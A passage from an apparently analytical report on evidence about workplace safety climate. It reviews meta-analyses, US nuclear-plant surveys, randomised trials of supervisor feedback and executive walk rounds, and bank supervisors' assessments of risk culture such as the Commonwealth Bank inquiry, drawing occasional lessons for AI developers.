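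Christian's team found that climate was more strongly linked to accidents in medical or official records than to accidents that workers reported themselves. The figures were −0.20 for recorded accidents and −0.13 for self-reported ones among individuals, and −0.42 and −0.21 among groups, although the last figure comes from only two studies. The link with accidents is therefore unlikely to arise just because people's moods affect what they report.

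Official records have a different fault, which is underreporting. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or losing a bonus. If workers hide more injuries where the climate is poor, the worst sites look safer than they are, and the true link between survey scores and accidents is stronger than the recorded one.

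*Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011) was broader, covering 203 samples and 186,440 people. It compared the demands of a job, such as hazards and complexity, with its resources, such as knowledge, autonomy and a supportive environment. Demands went with burnout, and burnt-out staff worked less safely, while resources went with engagement, and engaged staff worked more safely. The most important demand varied by industry, but a supportive environment was the resource that explained the most in every industry studied. That consistency is some reason to expect the finding to hold in industries not yet studied. But a supportive environment is a broader idea than safety climate, and a company could support its staff well and still rush its tests.

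These meta-analyses also draw on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had used separate data.

### Which comes first, the climate or the injuries

Poor survey scores can go with more past injuries because the injuries lowered the scores. For example, a warehouse worker might break an arm in March, leading the team to give the company poor marks for safety in a June survey. A researcher who compares that survey with the past year's injuries would find that a poor safety climate goes with more injuries.

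Beus and colleagues noticed that many studies had counted injuries from before the survey but treated the result as a test of whether safety climate prevents injuries. They sorted the studies by whether the survey or the injury count came first.

| Order of measurement | Samples | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries first, then individual workers' views of the climate | 32 | −0.16 |
| Injuries first, then the group's climate | 10 | −0.29 |
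| The group's climate first, then injuries | 11 | −0.24 |

They found only one study, of 49 workers, that measured individuals' views first and their injuries afterwards.

For groups, past injuries predicted climate slightly better than climate predicted future injuries, but the margins of error overlap almost completely, so the difference means little. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found the opposite, −0.33 when climate came first and −0.22 when injuries did, though it mixed individuals with groups. Beus and colleagues conclude that the influence runs both ways, which seems consistent with the available evidence.

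Even when climate is measured before injuries are counted, a low score can predict injuries if climate has no effect on them. For example, a team with old machinery may have injuries every year. Last year's injuries lower its climate score, and the machinery causes more injuries next year. The size of the resulting correlation depends on how stable injury rates are. If past injuries have a correlation of −0.29 with climate, and injury rates in successive years have a correlation of 0.6 (an assumed figure), this alone would produce a correlation of −0.29 × 0.6, or about −0.17. That is most of the −0.24 that Beus and colleagues found. Producing all of it would take a year-to-year correlation of about 0.83, which is high for events as irregular as injuries. So climate probably has some effect of its own, but that effect can't be assumed to account for the whole −0.24.

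Some questionnaires add a further problem by asking how dangerous the job is. A roofer would be right to call the work dangerous even if the employer were careful. In the few samples of groups that reported this topic separately, past injuries correlated at −0.47 with answers about job risk, a much stronger link than the −0.29 for climate as a whole. Beus and colleagues argue that such questions don't measure climate and that they inflate its apparent link with injuries. The studies that measured climate first had almost no such questions, which is another reason to trust those studies more.

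The predictive value of a survey also seems to fade. In the studies that measured climate first, the link between scores and injuries was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. The average period was about nine months. This result is tentative because it rests on only 11 samples, but it is a reason to repeat surveys rather than rely on a score from two years ago.

Studies that follow the same workplaces for years are rare. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, describe a five-year study by Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin. A group's climate predicted how motivated its members were to work safely, and motivation influenced how they behaved. Safer behaviour predicted fewer accidents the following year, but climate did not predict accidents directly. This could mean that climate affects accidents indirectly,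 through motivation and behaviour, with the effect weakening at each step, or that climate matters little. A single study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

*Human Resource Management Practices* gets round the problem in a different way, by leaving out staff opinion. Independent observers audited how 49 British organisations managed their staff, and the researchers then looked up the injury rates that a national regulator recorded one and two years later. They adjusted for the size of each organisation and how risky its industry was. Of the five management practices they examined, only empowerment, broadly how much say staff have over their work, predicted fewer injuries. The other four may have had effects too small to detect in a sample of 49. Staff mood and the organisations' own injury logs could not have produced this result, and the adjustment for industry deals with at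 least part of the old-machinery problem.

### What staff see in their managers

Some of the topics combined in a climate score are more closely linked to later injuries than others. Across ten samples in Beus and colleagues' analysis, staff ratings of management's commitment to safety had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, meaning that higher ratings went with fewer injuries. This was the only topic for which the researchers could expect the link to be in the same direction in nearly all workplaces. Higher scores for safety procedures and safety communication went, if anything, with slightly more injuries later, but these results come from only four samples with 96 groups in total.

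This fits the idea that staff watch what leaders care about and pay less attention to the paperwork. It fits less well with another result, a correlation of only −0.09 with later injuries when the questions were about managers' safety practices instead of their commitment. Researchers don't label these topics consistently, so the gap may come from how they sorted the questions. People may also form a general opinion of their managers and answer from that.

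In 2015, the economists Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales tested a similar distinction, using financial performance instead of injuries as the outcome. They recorded which values large American companies advertised on their websites, and integrity was among the most common. They also used a large employee survey that asked whether managers were honest and whether their actions matched their words. Companies whose staff saw managers as honest and ethical performed better, but the advertised values had no detectable link with performance.

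The advertised values unsurprisingly predicted nothing, because a claim of integrity cannot distinguish honest companies if almost every company makes it. The result supports defining tone from the top by what staff perceive, and a board will learn little about its company's tone from the chief executive's speeches. But the study is limited as evidence about safety because it measured profit rather than accidents, and a company may do well for years by taking risks that have not yet gone wrong. The direction of cause is again unclear, since managers find it easier to keep their promises when business is good. The companies had also chosen to take part in the survey, and firms that expect bad answers tend to stay away.

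### The American nuclear plants

Nuclear power is the closest comparison for a technology that could cause a rare disaster. In the summer of 2010, Morrow and colleagues collected survey answers from 2,876 people at 63 nuclear sites, 97% of those operating in the United States. About 48% of the people invited responded. The final questionnaire had 60 statements, on topics including the quality of training and management's commitment. Two of the three researchers worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates the plants, and the third worked for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry body that owned the survey data.

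Because no plant had a meltdown to study, the researchers used 11 measures of trouble that regulators and operators already tracked. They compared each site's average survey score with these measures for 2010 and again for 2011. The table shows seven of the 11 measures. A dagger marks results that chance would produce less than 5% of the time if there were no real link.

| Sign of trouble | 2010 | 2011 |
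|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37† | −0.27† |
| Complaints that staff took to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36† |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27† | −0.45† |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36† | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31† |
| Level of extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30† |
| Accidents to staff | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Sites with better scores generally had fewer problems. Over both years, 13 of the 22 comparisons were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about one. The measures overlap, so the 13 results are not independent, but chance is unlikely to explain so many.

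The results also vary from year to year, and much of that variation is due to the small number of sites. If the true correlation were −0.24, a study of 63 sites would find a statistically significant result only about half the time. The 2011 correlation of −0.27 with shutdowns could reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.02 to −0.49. Results for single topics vary even more. In 2010, training quality had the strongest correlation with shutdowns of any topic, at −0.46, but a year later it was −0.09. The 2010 figure alone was too uncertain to guide a plant's spending on training.

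The survey's timing leaves it partly unclear whether low scores led to problems at the plants or resulted from them. The survey ran from mid-June to mid-August, while the 2010 measures cover the whole calendar year, so a shutdown in February could have lowered the scores in July. The 2011 figures cover a period after the survey, but a plant with problems in 2010 may well have had the same ones in 2011, and the researchers did not adjust for its earlier record. They acknowledge that a single survey cannot establish cause.

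The finding about complaints is perhaps the most useful for other companies. At sites with lower scores in 2010, more people took complaints to the regulator in 2011. The link was strongest, at −0.48, for what the researchers call questioning attitude, which includes whether staff promptly identify and report problems. Morrow and colleagues suggest that people who take a concern outside may have lost confidence in their employer's own process. Many other things could prompt a complaint, but a board can count complaints to outsiders fairly easily and would have reason to ask why if the number rose.

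Nearly everyone agreed that raising safety concerns was their personal responsibility, with an average score of 6.54 out of 7, so the question was almost useless for telling good plants from bad ones. The overall average of 5.61 did not prove that the industry's culture was healthy either, because, as the researchers point out, nobody has established what score a healthy culture should get.

Staff accidents, the measure that most earlier research relied on, had no significant link with culture in either year. This is weak evidence that personal injuries and reactor safety are separate matters, although BP was by then already the standard example of a company that had treated low injury rates as proof of a safe plant. The nuclear sites averaged only 0.10 accidents per 200,000 hours worked, or about one a year at a site with 1,000 full-time staff. With so few accidents, whether a site has none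 or two in a year is largely luck, which would hide a real link.

### From common injuries to rare catastrophes

The shortage of events is far worse for disasters. Suppose each of the 63 sites has, on average, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe accident each year, and the half with the poorer culture runs three times the risk of the other half. The expected number of severe accidents across all the sites would be 0.63 per decade, and more likely than not there would be none. Researchers would have to wait about 160 years to collect ten, so they could not use a study of this kind to detect the tripled risk in time.

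Researchers therefore study smaller events and assume that these share causes with the large ones. This is reasonable for some pairs of events, such as an unplanned reactor shutdown and a reactor accident, which can both start with poor maintenance. It is less reasonable for a slip on the stairs and a reactor accident. In studies that measured climate first, Beus and colleagues found a correlation of −0.26 with later injuries when the studies included minor ones, but −0.08 when they counted only the more serious ones. The lower figure comes from only two samples with 50 groups, so it may be due to chance, but it goes against the idea that the link gets stronger as the harm gets worse.

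Another difference between software and factory work is that software staff may not see the harm when something goes wrong. In a factory, the people who answer the survey are the ones who get hurt, and climate scores match injury records partly because staff have seen the injuries and marked the company down. At an AI developer, the harm from a badly tested model may fall on strangers months later, and the engineers may never hear of it. Their scores then would not reflect that harm, so a high score could mean that the company is careful, or only that nothing has gone wrong where the staff could see it.

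Harm from a flawed AI model is also harder to trace to one team than a forklift accident in a warehouse, because many teams work on the model. The team with the worst habits may be hard to identify even afterwards. A company that wanted to repeat the injury research on itself would need about 134 teams, each with its own record of failures, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.24. Few AI developers could supply that many separate records, so several would have to pool their data.

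Studies of technology companies could at least use outcomes closer to the danger than injuries are. The nuclear measures have rough equivalents in software: emergency withdrawals of a model, safety tests rerun because of a mistake, and concerns that staff took to a regulator or a journalist. These events happen often enough to be counted. Whether they share causes with a catastrophe is an engineering judgement that a correlation with staff survey scores can't settle.

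## Experiments that tried to change safety behaviour

To test whether a better safety climate makes work safer, researchers have to improve the climate in some teams, leave similar teams alone and compare the two. The comparison is fairest when researchers assign teams at random, because the groups then differ at the start only by chance. Few researchers have done this, and most of them worked in factories and hospitals. The best results came from programmes that showed supervisors how they came across to their staff when talking about safety. Executive visits to the front line had no clear benefit on average, and in the largest trial they left staff slightly less positive than before.

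### Feedback for supervisors

In *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, Zohar (2002) studied 36 work groups in a metal-processing plant, 18 whose supervisors took part in a programme and 18 controls. Interviewers repeatedly asked workers about their latest conversation with their supervisor. Each week, supervisors in the programme learned how many of these conversations had been about safety. Their managers saw the same figures and used them to make clear that safety was a high priority.

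In *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, Zohar and Luria (2003) report that the share of supervisors' conversations that dealt with safety rose from 9% to an average of 58%. Minor injuries fell and safety climate scores rose, while the control groups did not change. Later trials measured behaviour or opinions instead of injuries, so this study remains the most direct evidence that changing what supervisors say can prevent harm.

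Zohar and Luria then repeated the programme at an oil refinery, a plant that makes pasta and baked goods, and a dairy. For three months, supervisors received feedback every two weeks and agreed a goal with their own manager for the next two weeks. Senior managers saw summaries in their regular meetings, alongside output figures. Observers counted unsafe acts from two months before the programme until four months after it.

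| Workplace | Conversations that touched on safety | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Refinery, refining section | 35% → 70% | 20% → almost none |
| Refinery, canning and distribution | 25% → 65% | 30% → almost none |
| Pasta and baked goods | 54% → 68% | 16% → almost none |
| Dairy | 15% → nearly 50% | Fell to about 30% |

These plants had no control groups, so the changes could have other causes. The pasta plant's new majority owner, for example, was already pushing for better safety. Observers also kept visiting after the feedback stopped, which may have reminded everyone to be careful.

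The dairy had the weakest results. Workers there jammed doors open because closing a door behind a cart or forklift meant stopping twice. At the end of the experiment they still jammed them open about 40% of the time, though their other unsafe habits had declined more. The habit that saved the most effort was the hardest to change. AI developers face the same difficulty when the safer choice, such as rerunning a full set of tests, is also slower.

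Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, ran a stricter test at a company that builds parts of large metal structures. They randomly assigned 13 teams to the programme and 13 to a control group. Students phoned seven to nine workers in each team and asked six questions about their last conversation with the supervisor, such as whether he made them feel that he cared about their safety. Supervisors in the programme saw their team's average answers in two private meetings, six weeks apart, and set themselves a target for the next round. Graduate students with about an hour of training ran these meetings.

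The researchers measured the results six to eight weeks after the programme ended.

| Measure | Teams with feedback | Control teams |
|---|---|---|
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 |
| Workers' reports of their own safety behaviour (1–5) | 2.81 → 3.20 | 2.75 → 2.93 |
| Workload (1–5) | 2.75 → 2.37 | 2.73 → 2.64 |
| Safety audit (1–10) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 |

The audit is the most convincing of these measures because two outside consultants scored the teams without knowing which were in the programme. It covered hazards the teams could control, such as how they handled materials.

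The phone calls were effectively a pulse survey. Workers in the control teams answered the same questions, but their supervisors did not see the answers until the trial was over. These workers still reported working more safely than before, which Zohar and Polachek think was probably due to their exposure to the project, including the phone interviews. Asking staff about safety may therefore do some good by itself. But the reported gain was about twice as large in the teams whose supervisors saw the answers and set themselves a goal, and only those teams improved their audit scores.

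The trial has several weaknesses. The audit result only narrowly reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. One supervisor who was about to retire refused to take part, so the researchers swapped his team with one from the control group, a small breach of the random assignment. The published table also contains an error: it gives average ratings of 0.77 and 0.84 for messages about teamwork on a scale whose lowest score is 1. A planned one-year follow-up did not take place because the company changed owners.

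The researchers also did not measure output. Workers in the programme heard much less from their supervisors about speed, and they reported a lighter workload, so some of the gain in safety may have come from slower production. That might be worthwhile, but a company would want to know how much output it would lose. Zohar and Luria, however, say that output held up in their three plants.

Construction is a harder setting because crews move around and the site changes every week. In a study published in 2010, the Danish researcher Pete Kines and colleagues followed five construction crews for 42 weeks. They coached the foremen of two crews to bring safety into their daily conversations and gave them feedback every two weeks. The share of safety checks passed rose by 7% in one coached crew and 12% in the other, while the three control crews showed no significant change. Survey answers improved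 on only one topic in one crew. Behaviour can evidently change before opinions do, and a company that looked only at its survey would have called this programme a failure. But only two crews were coached, so much of the improvement could be due to their having good foremen.

### Visits from executives

Hospitals have widely adopted a simpler idea, in which executives walk around the wards and ask staff what could harm patients. Thomas, Sexton and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*, tested it at a large teaching hospital in Houston. They randomly chose 11 of 23 units to receive the visits. An executive visited each one three times, about once a month, and talked with staff for 30 to 60 minutes.

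The visits made no detectable difference. Afterwards, nurses in the visited units rated the safety climate 78.3 out of 100, and nurses in the other units rated it 77.9. The researchers found no effect on other staff either.

They nevertheless concluded that the visits improve the attitudes of nurses who attend. The 85 nurses in visited units who recalled attending averaged 81.0, compared with 74.9 for control nurses who said they had attended no visit. But attendance was not random. All the visits took place during the day, when night nurses were off, and nurses with a low opinion of management could stay away.

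The published averages give another reason to doubt that the visits caused the gap. The control nurses averaged 77.9 overall and those who had attended no visits averaged 74.9, so the rest must have averaged about 82. These were mainly nurses who either were not sure whether they had attended or had attended while working in another unit. They were as positive as the nurses who attended in the visited units. This rough calculation suggests that nurses who say they attended no visits are less positive to begin with.

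The trial may also have understated the benefit. Before repeating the survey, the hospital dealt with eight of the 12 problems that staff had raised, and some of the fixes applied to every unit, so the control units improved too.

*The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (Tucker and Singer, 2013) reports a much larger trial, which lasted 18 months. The researchers randomly chose 24 of 92 American hospitals for the programme, and 20 completed it. Executives watched staff at work, held open meetings about safety, and then met local managers and some of the staff to decide which problems to tackle. The researchers encouraged managers to tell staff what had come of it. Before and after the programme, nurses rated on a five-point scale whether quality and safety were improving.

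The average rating fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the work areas with the programme and stayed at about 3.8 in the control hospitals. After adjusting for differences such as hospital size, Tucker and Singer estimated that the programme had lowered ratings by 0.17 points, plus or minus 0.16. They think the executives raised expectations and then failed to meet them. The average work area reported 19 problems, and the hospital acted on 11 of them.

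That explanation is plausible, but it is also possible that spending an hour listing everything that could go wrong on a ward makes people view it more negatively, even if it is no more dangerous. The trial cannot rule this out, because the hospitals refused to share their records of safety incidents. The researchers found no significant link between the programme and clinical results that hospitals published later. The trial is therefore evidence that visits can worsen people's opinions, but it does not establish how visits affect patients.

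### What separated helpful visits from harmful ones

Results varied widely between work areas. Ratings rose by 0.38 to 1.33 points in the best quarter of areas and fell by 0.38 to 2.25 points in the worst quarter. Tucker and Singer looked for what the successful areas had in common.

Across 24 work areas in eight hospitals, ratings rose more where a larger share of the solved problems were easy ones, which staff could fix within 30 days. The estimate implies that an area where half the solved problems were easy would gain about 0.5 points more than an area where none were. The researchers had first expected hospitals to do best by tackling the most dangerous problems. The hospitals scored each problem for severity and likelihood, and areas that solved more of their highest-scoring problems did no better than the others.

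Ratings also rose more where executives took personal responsibility for getting problems fixed. If executives took on half of an area's problems instead of none, the expected gain was about 0.4 points. This result, from 58 work areas, is a little firmer. It is also relevant to risk ownership, which depends on the owner having the power to act. A ward manager responsible for a problem with late laboratory results cannot make the laboratory work faster, but an executive in charge of both departments can.

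Both effects are smaller than the article's text suggests. The text states that an increase of one standard deviation (27 percentage points) in the share of easy problems went with a gain of a full point, but the article's regression table implies a gain of about 0.27 points. The figure for executives' responsibility is overstated in the same way and should be about 0.18 points instead of 0.79.

The researchers' notes from their visits illustrate the pattern. In one surgical ward, the medication room was too small for two nurses to prepare medicines at the same time. Executives saw this for themselves, discussed it with staff and moved the work to a larger room, and the ward's ratings rose by about a third. At another hospital, emergency department staff complained about long waits for test results. The manager spent the whole safety meeting asking them to rank their problems, leaving no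 time to discuss solutions. The department solved none of the problems, and its ratings fell by about a third.

At other hospitals, a safety committee had to approve each problem before anyone could work on it. "You can't fix them all, but you have to prioritize," the chief executive of one such hospital told the researchers. Its safety officer had seen staff become more aware of the problems and then resent that nothing happened. In Relias Media's *Popularity of safety walks surges*, Singer advises hospitals to do something else if they lack the commitment, because asking about problems and then ignoring them creates "a negative spiral around safety culture".

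This fits the idea that staff speak up when they expect a response, but the evidence is weaker than the stories suggest. Hospitals were randomly assigned to run the programme, but the choice of which problems to solve and who took responsibility was not random, so well-run wards may have had both easier problems and happier nurses. The correlation between the share of problems an area acted on and its change in ratings was also only 0.08, and it should be much higher if action in general were what counted. Perhaps it matters more that staff see a fix quickly and know who is behind it.

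It would also be dangerous for a company to treat this result as a reason to leave its worst hazards for later. The nurses were rating progress, and ten small repairs are easier to notice than one change that prevents a rare death. At an AI developer, fixing a slow reporting form might raise survey scores more than closing a serious security gap. The sensible reading is that easy fixes earn trust and can go ahead while specialists work on the hard problems, which is close to what Tucker and Singer recommend.

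Tucker and Singer review earlier studies of executive visits, which are no more encouraging. In one, seven hospitals started a programme and only two kept it up for three years. Those two reported a better safety climate, but the researchers did not report results for the other five. At a veterans' hospital, the climate worsened in two units with visits and held steady or improved in two without them.

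### A trial of psychological safety among office staff

The closest comparison to a technology company is a trial at the drug maker Sandoz, then part of Novartis. Its participants worked mainly in drug development and sales. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, randomly divided about 1,000 teams into three groups in the autumn of 2021. For six weeks, managers in two of the groups received emails asking them to hold weekly one-to-one meetings with each team member. Managers in one group were told to ask what mattered to team members as individuals, such as their career hopes or work-life balance. Managers in the other were told to ask team members what stood in the way of their work. Managers in the control group were told only that the company was studying meeting habits.

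The company already ran regular staff surveys, so the researchers timed the programme to fall between two of them. They measured psychological safety by asking whether people felt safe sharing feedback with colleagues and thought their team valued different perspectives. Scores started at an average of about 83 out of 100 and rose 1.8 points more in the group that focused on individual needs than in the control group. The group that focused on tasks gained 0.8 points, which could be due to chance.

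The average gain of 1.8 points is small, but the emails and one-page guide cost very little and managers were free to ignore them. Calendar records, available for a minority of teams, suggest that managers in the needs group added about 0.4 meetings per person per month. Teams that started in the lowest third gained 4.4 points from the focus on needs, while those in the highest third gained nothing. Talking about tasks helped only the middle third, by 3.0 points. Castro and colleagues report the same pattern in the 2025 version of the paper and add that the programme worked especially well for junior leaders and majority-male teams.

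The programme had no detectable effect on agreement with the statement "I feel free to speak my mind without fear of negative consequences" in the company's other survey. This is the most important result for safety, because the question comes closest to measuring whether an engineer would report a danger beyond the team. Castro and colleagues read the result as a true absence of effect, but their margin of error is nearly 2 points either way, so a gain as large as the one within teams remains possible.

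Only about half of the trial's teams had enough answers in both surveys to enter the main analysis, and the final survey came soon after the six weeks ended. Employees felt better supported by their managers, but the researchers did not count concerns raised, mistakes admitted or decisions changed, so it is not known whether employees brought their managers more bad news.

### Pay and culture in the laboratory

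None of these programmes changed pay. Sheedy, Zhang and Tam (2019), in *Incentives and culture in risk compliance*, tested the effect of pay on 269 finance professionals. Participants had a one-hour session in which they could make up to 60 investments. For each one, they did a simple calculation and decided whether to invest, with a risk policy to follow. Some earned a fixed amount, and others were paid based on expected profits.

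Fixed pay raised the share of people who complied with the policy by as much as 25 percentage points, and it did not reduce productivity. PFL Research's *Profit-first culture study* reports 68.6% compliance without incentives and 42.3% with them. Even with fixed pay, nearly a third of these professionals did not comply with a rule they had just been given. Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts the drop under incentives, since profit was easy to reward and care was not. The productivity result is more surprising, and it may not hold in jobs where good work takes months of effort.

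The researchers also tried to vary the culture. Participants read a short text and saw a picture that emphasised either profit or risk management, and both reappeared at regular intervals. In a press release from FINSIA (2017), a professional body for finance in Australia and New Zealand, Sheedy said the study confirmed that risk culture is an important determinant of compliance. But the experiment is better evidence about pay than about culture, because a short text and a picture are a poor substitute for years of watching who gets promoted.

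Other laboratory work suggests that a culture may not influence people in the expected direction. Cohn and co-authors reminded employees of several banks of their profession before giving them an investment task with real money. The reminder made them take significantly less risk, the opposite of what we would expect if banking culture encouraged gambling. A short experiment cannot reproduce the pressure of a trading desk in the last week of the quarter, but the result counts against the view that bankers' professional norms caused the financial crisis.

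### Which part of the programmes worked

The trials differ most in what they measured, which makes their results hard to rank.

| Trial | Assigned by chance? | Behaviour or conditions | Staff opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor feedback (Zohar) | Yes | Fewer minor injuries | Better climate |
| Supervisor feedback (Zohar and Luria) | No control group | Fewer unsafe acts | Better climate in the one plant that measured it |
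| Supervisor feedback (Zohar and Polachek) | Yes | Better audit scores | Better climate |
| Foreman coaching (Kines and colleagues) | No, but with controls | More safety checks passed | Little change |
| Executive visits (Thomas and colleagues) | Yes | Not measured | No difference |
| Executive visits (Tucker and Singer) | Yes | No significant link with later clinical results | Slightly worse |
| One-to-one meetings (Castro and colleagues) | Yes | More meetings | Slightly better within teams |
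| Fixed pay (Sheedy and colleagues) | Yes | More compliance | Not the main outcome |

All four programmes that worked through supervisors improved something an outsider could observe. In each, supervisors learned how they came across to their own staff and then tried to do better. Pressure from above may help, but it does not seem essential. Zohar's first programme gave the figures to the supervisors' managers, while Zohar and Polachek kept them private and still found an effect. This matters for any company that plans to send team results up the hierarchy, because privacy may have made supervisors less defensive and workers more honest. No researcher has directly compared private feedback with feedback that is also reported to managers.

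Supervisors' conversations have more effect than executives' visits, perhaps partly because they happen more often. The Houston executives spent at most three hours with each unit over three months, and only about a third of the nurses who later answered the survey recalled attending. A supervisor talks to the same people several times a day, and each conversation about a late delivery is a chance to show whether safety or the schedule takes priority.

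Three of the four supervisor studies come from one research group, which also designed the method. Other teams need to repeat the work, preferably in offices. These studies also measured behaviour that was easy to see, such as wearing earplugs or cleaning up spilt oil. An AI safety engineer's most important act may be to doubt a reassuring test result, and an observer with a checklist could not count that.

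Little is known about how long the effects last. Zohar and Luria followed three plants for four months after the feedback ended, and conversations about safety were still becoming more frequent in two of them. The randomised trial by Zohar and Polachek stopped after two months. Managers change jobs and deadlines return, so a company that tries such a programme should expect to repeat it.

### What reviews found and what remains untested

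Systematic reviews, which search for every study on a question, confirm that there is little evidence. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (2022) lists ten studies of programmes aimed at safety climate and norms, of which only Zohar's 2002 trial used random assignment. It includes no studies of changing a safety culture. *Systematic Review of Workplace Interventions to Support Young Workers’ Safety* (2024) found three studies of safety climate and insufficient evidence to guide policy.

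Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018) count eight earlier studies that tested programmes of this kind and note that most focused on supervisors. Their own experiment, *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, covered 520 employees of five health care organisations. The programme and control groups were alike beforehand, but afterwards the programme group had higher safety climate and behaviour scores. In that group, scores were highest among employees who saw real changes to work procedures and whose supervisors backed the programme.

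A programme can also raise a climate score without a measurable change in working conditions. *Reducing Psychosocial Risk Factors and Improving Employee Well-Being in Emergency Departments* describes a programme to improve psychosocial safety climate, which is how much priority staff think management gives to their mental health. Scores rose by 0.24 points in the departments that took part and did not change in the others. But the departments showed no significant difference in job demands, support or well-being. These may have needed more time to change. Meanwhile, a board that saw only the climate score would think the problem was being solved.

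Trials of ordinary survey feedback, where a company surveys its staff and gives the results to managers, are even rarer. In symposium slides, Zohar (2016) concluded that a leadership workshop followed by feedback from monthly climate surveys can improve safety performance. Because the workshop and surveys were combined, their separate effects can't be distinguished. The phone interviews in the trial by Zohar and Polachek are better evidence. They support using a short survey that asks about a manager's recent conduct and gives that manager the results within weeks, but they provide little support for an annual questionnaire whose average goes into a slide deck.

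No published trial has tested whether having a board of directors review survey results helps. The closest is Zohar and Luria's work, in which senior managers saw regular summaries, but every plant received these summaries together with the feedback for supervisors. There also seems to be no controlled trial of any of these programmes at a software company or AI developer, including in 2025 and 2026.

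Board review is hard to test because a company has only one board. A company could still randomly choose half of its units for detailed review. The board would see full results for those units and ask management to respond, but would see only the overall average for the rest. After a year, the company could compare how long safety concerns had stayed open in each half. The board would still need to see alarming results from any unit, since no director should ignore a collapse in a safety team for the sake of an experiment.

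The small number of teams is the bigger obstacle. A trial of 40 teams, split in half, would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the programme shifted scores by about 0.9 standard deviations. The gain in psychological safety at Sandoz was 0.16. Adjusting for each team's earlier scores would help, but not enough, so AI developers would have to run such a trial together. A single company could more easily test whether feedback changes how its managers talk about safety. In the trial by Zohar and Polachek, workers' ratings of how much safety mattered to their supervisor rose from 1.84 to 2.78 on a three-point scale, a change large enough to detect with a few dozen teams.

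## What bank supervisors learned from assessing risk culture

No trial has tested board review of risk culture, but banking provides many cases. Bank supervisors, the public officials who check that banks operate safely, have assessed risk culture since the early 2010s, and Australian rules require a bank's board to form its own view of the bank's risk culture. Supervisors have found serious weaknesses through their assessments, but they have had much more trouble showing that a weakness has gone.

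### How a supervisor goes about it

The Dutch central bank began supervising behaviour and culture in 2011 and hired organisational psychologists to work alongside its ordinary examiners. The teams read policies, board papers and minutes, and may send staff a questionnaire. They interview directors and managers separately. They also sit in on a board meeting and note who speaks, who interrupts whom and what happens after someone disagrees. Finally, they present their interpretation to the board and use its reaction as further evidence.

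Each of these sources is weak by itself. Suppose the minutes show that a board approved every proposal last year without a vote against. The chair calls the debates lively, two directors admit in private that they have stopped objecting, and at the observed meeting the chief executive answers questions meant for the head of risk. Any one of these could have an innocent explanation, but together they suggest that nobody challenges the chief executive. Directors may behave better than usual with a psychologist in the room, which is one reason to compare what they do there with last year's minutes.

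The European Central Bank uses much the same tools, and some of its findings don't depend on a theory of culture. For example, *Strong risk culture — sound banks* (2023) reports that many banks based bonuses too heavily on financial results, even for staff in control functions and for chief risk officers. A supervisor can establish this by reading the bonus rules.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, also uses a large staff survey. APRA's *Transforming risk culture* describes about 40 questions under ten headings, some about behaviour and others about formal structures such as reporting systems. Before it had this survey, APRA ran an inquiry whose report most Australian bank directors have probably read.

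### Commonwealth Bank: three red reports

In August 2017 APRA set up an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest financial institution. The bank had been through a string of scandals, and the government's financial crime agency had just taken it to court for breaking money-laundering law, a case the bank later settled for A$700 million. Laker, Broadbent and Samuel had a little over six months to complete the inquiry. For their report, *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (2018), they interviewed directors and staff, read minutes and internal audits, and surveyed employees.

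Their account of the money-laundering controls shows how a board can miss a warning its own auditors keep repeating. Internal audit issued a "Red" report, its most serious grade, in 2013. It issued a second in 2015, noting that one issue had not progressed "due to a lack of ownership". In a third, in September 2016, it found that significant problems from both earlier reports remained.

The board's audit committee, which described its own style as a "light hand on the tiller", heard about these reports only in summary. Apart from the chair, its members rarely asked for the full text. The managers who owned the problems did not routinely have to appear before the committee, and nobody gave it regular figures on how often they had extended their deadlines.

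The board's risk committee was even less involved with the problem. Some directors sat on both committees, which should have kept each informed of the other's work, yet the audit committee made no formal referral to the risk committee when it discussed the second report. Members who sat only on the risk committee could not recall receiving any of the Red reports. Money laundering reached the top of the bank's list of operational risks in November 2016, about three years after the first Red report.

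The failure came after internal audit, the third of the three lines of defence, had done its job. The auditors had found the fault, graded it correctly and reported it three times.

Laker and colleagues blame complacency for much of this. The bank ranked first in Australia on many financial measures, and its people concluded that it must be well run and cautious about risk. The panel called this "chronic ease", in contrast to the chronic unease that has helped make other industries safer. Directors and senior managers told the panel that the bank's governance was very effective, and called the audit committee "slick" and "world class". On the risk committee, the chair and the chief risk officer were so respected, and worked so closely together, that other participants felt the real meeting had already taken place.

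The panel also found a pleasant workplace where people trusted their colleagues and assumed good intentions. It thought these strengths had become harmful, because executives hesitated to raise concerns about one another's divisions and staff too readily excused bad results when someone had meant well.

The bank's board was already receiving some culture indicators, which is relevant to any company that plans to send them to its own board. The bank had a sound definition of risk culture, a framework for assessing it and, in the panel's view, some robust metrics. But the 2017 report to the board proposed changes to frameworks and policies and largely failed to address the problems that outside reviewers had found. Directors received other figures only as totals, which can hide a sharp rise in one risk. Neither the board nor its risk committee received any analysis of customer complaints, but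 directors did see the bank's high average satisfaction scores, which were the good news they expected.

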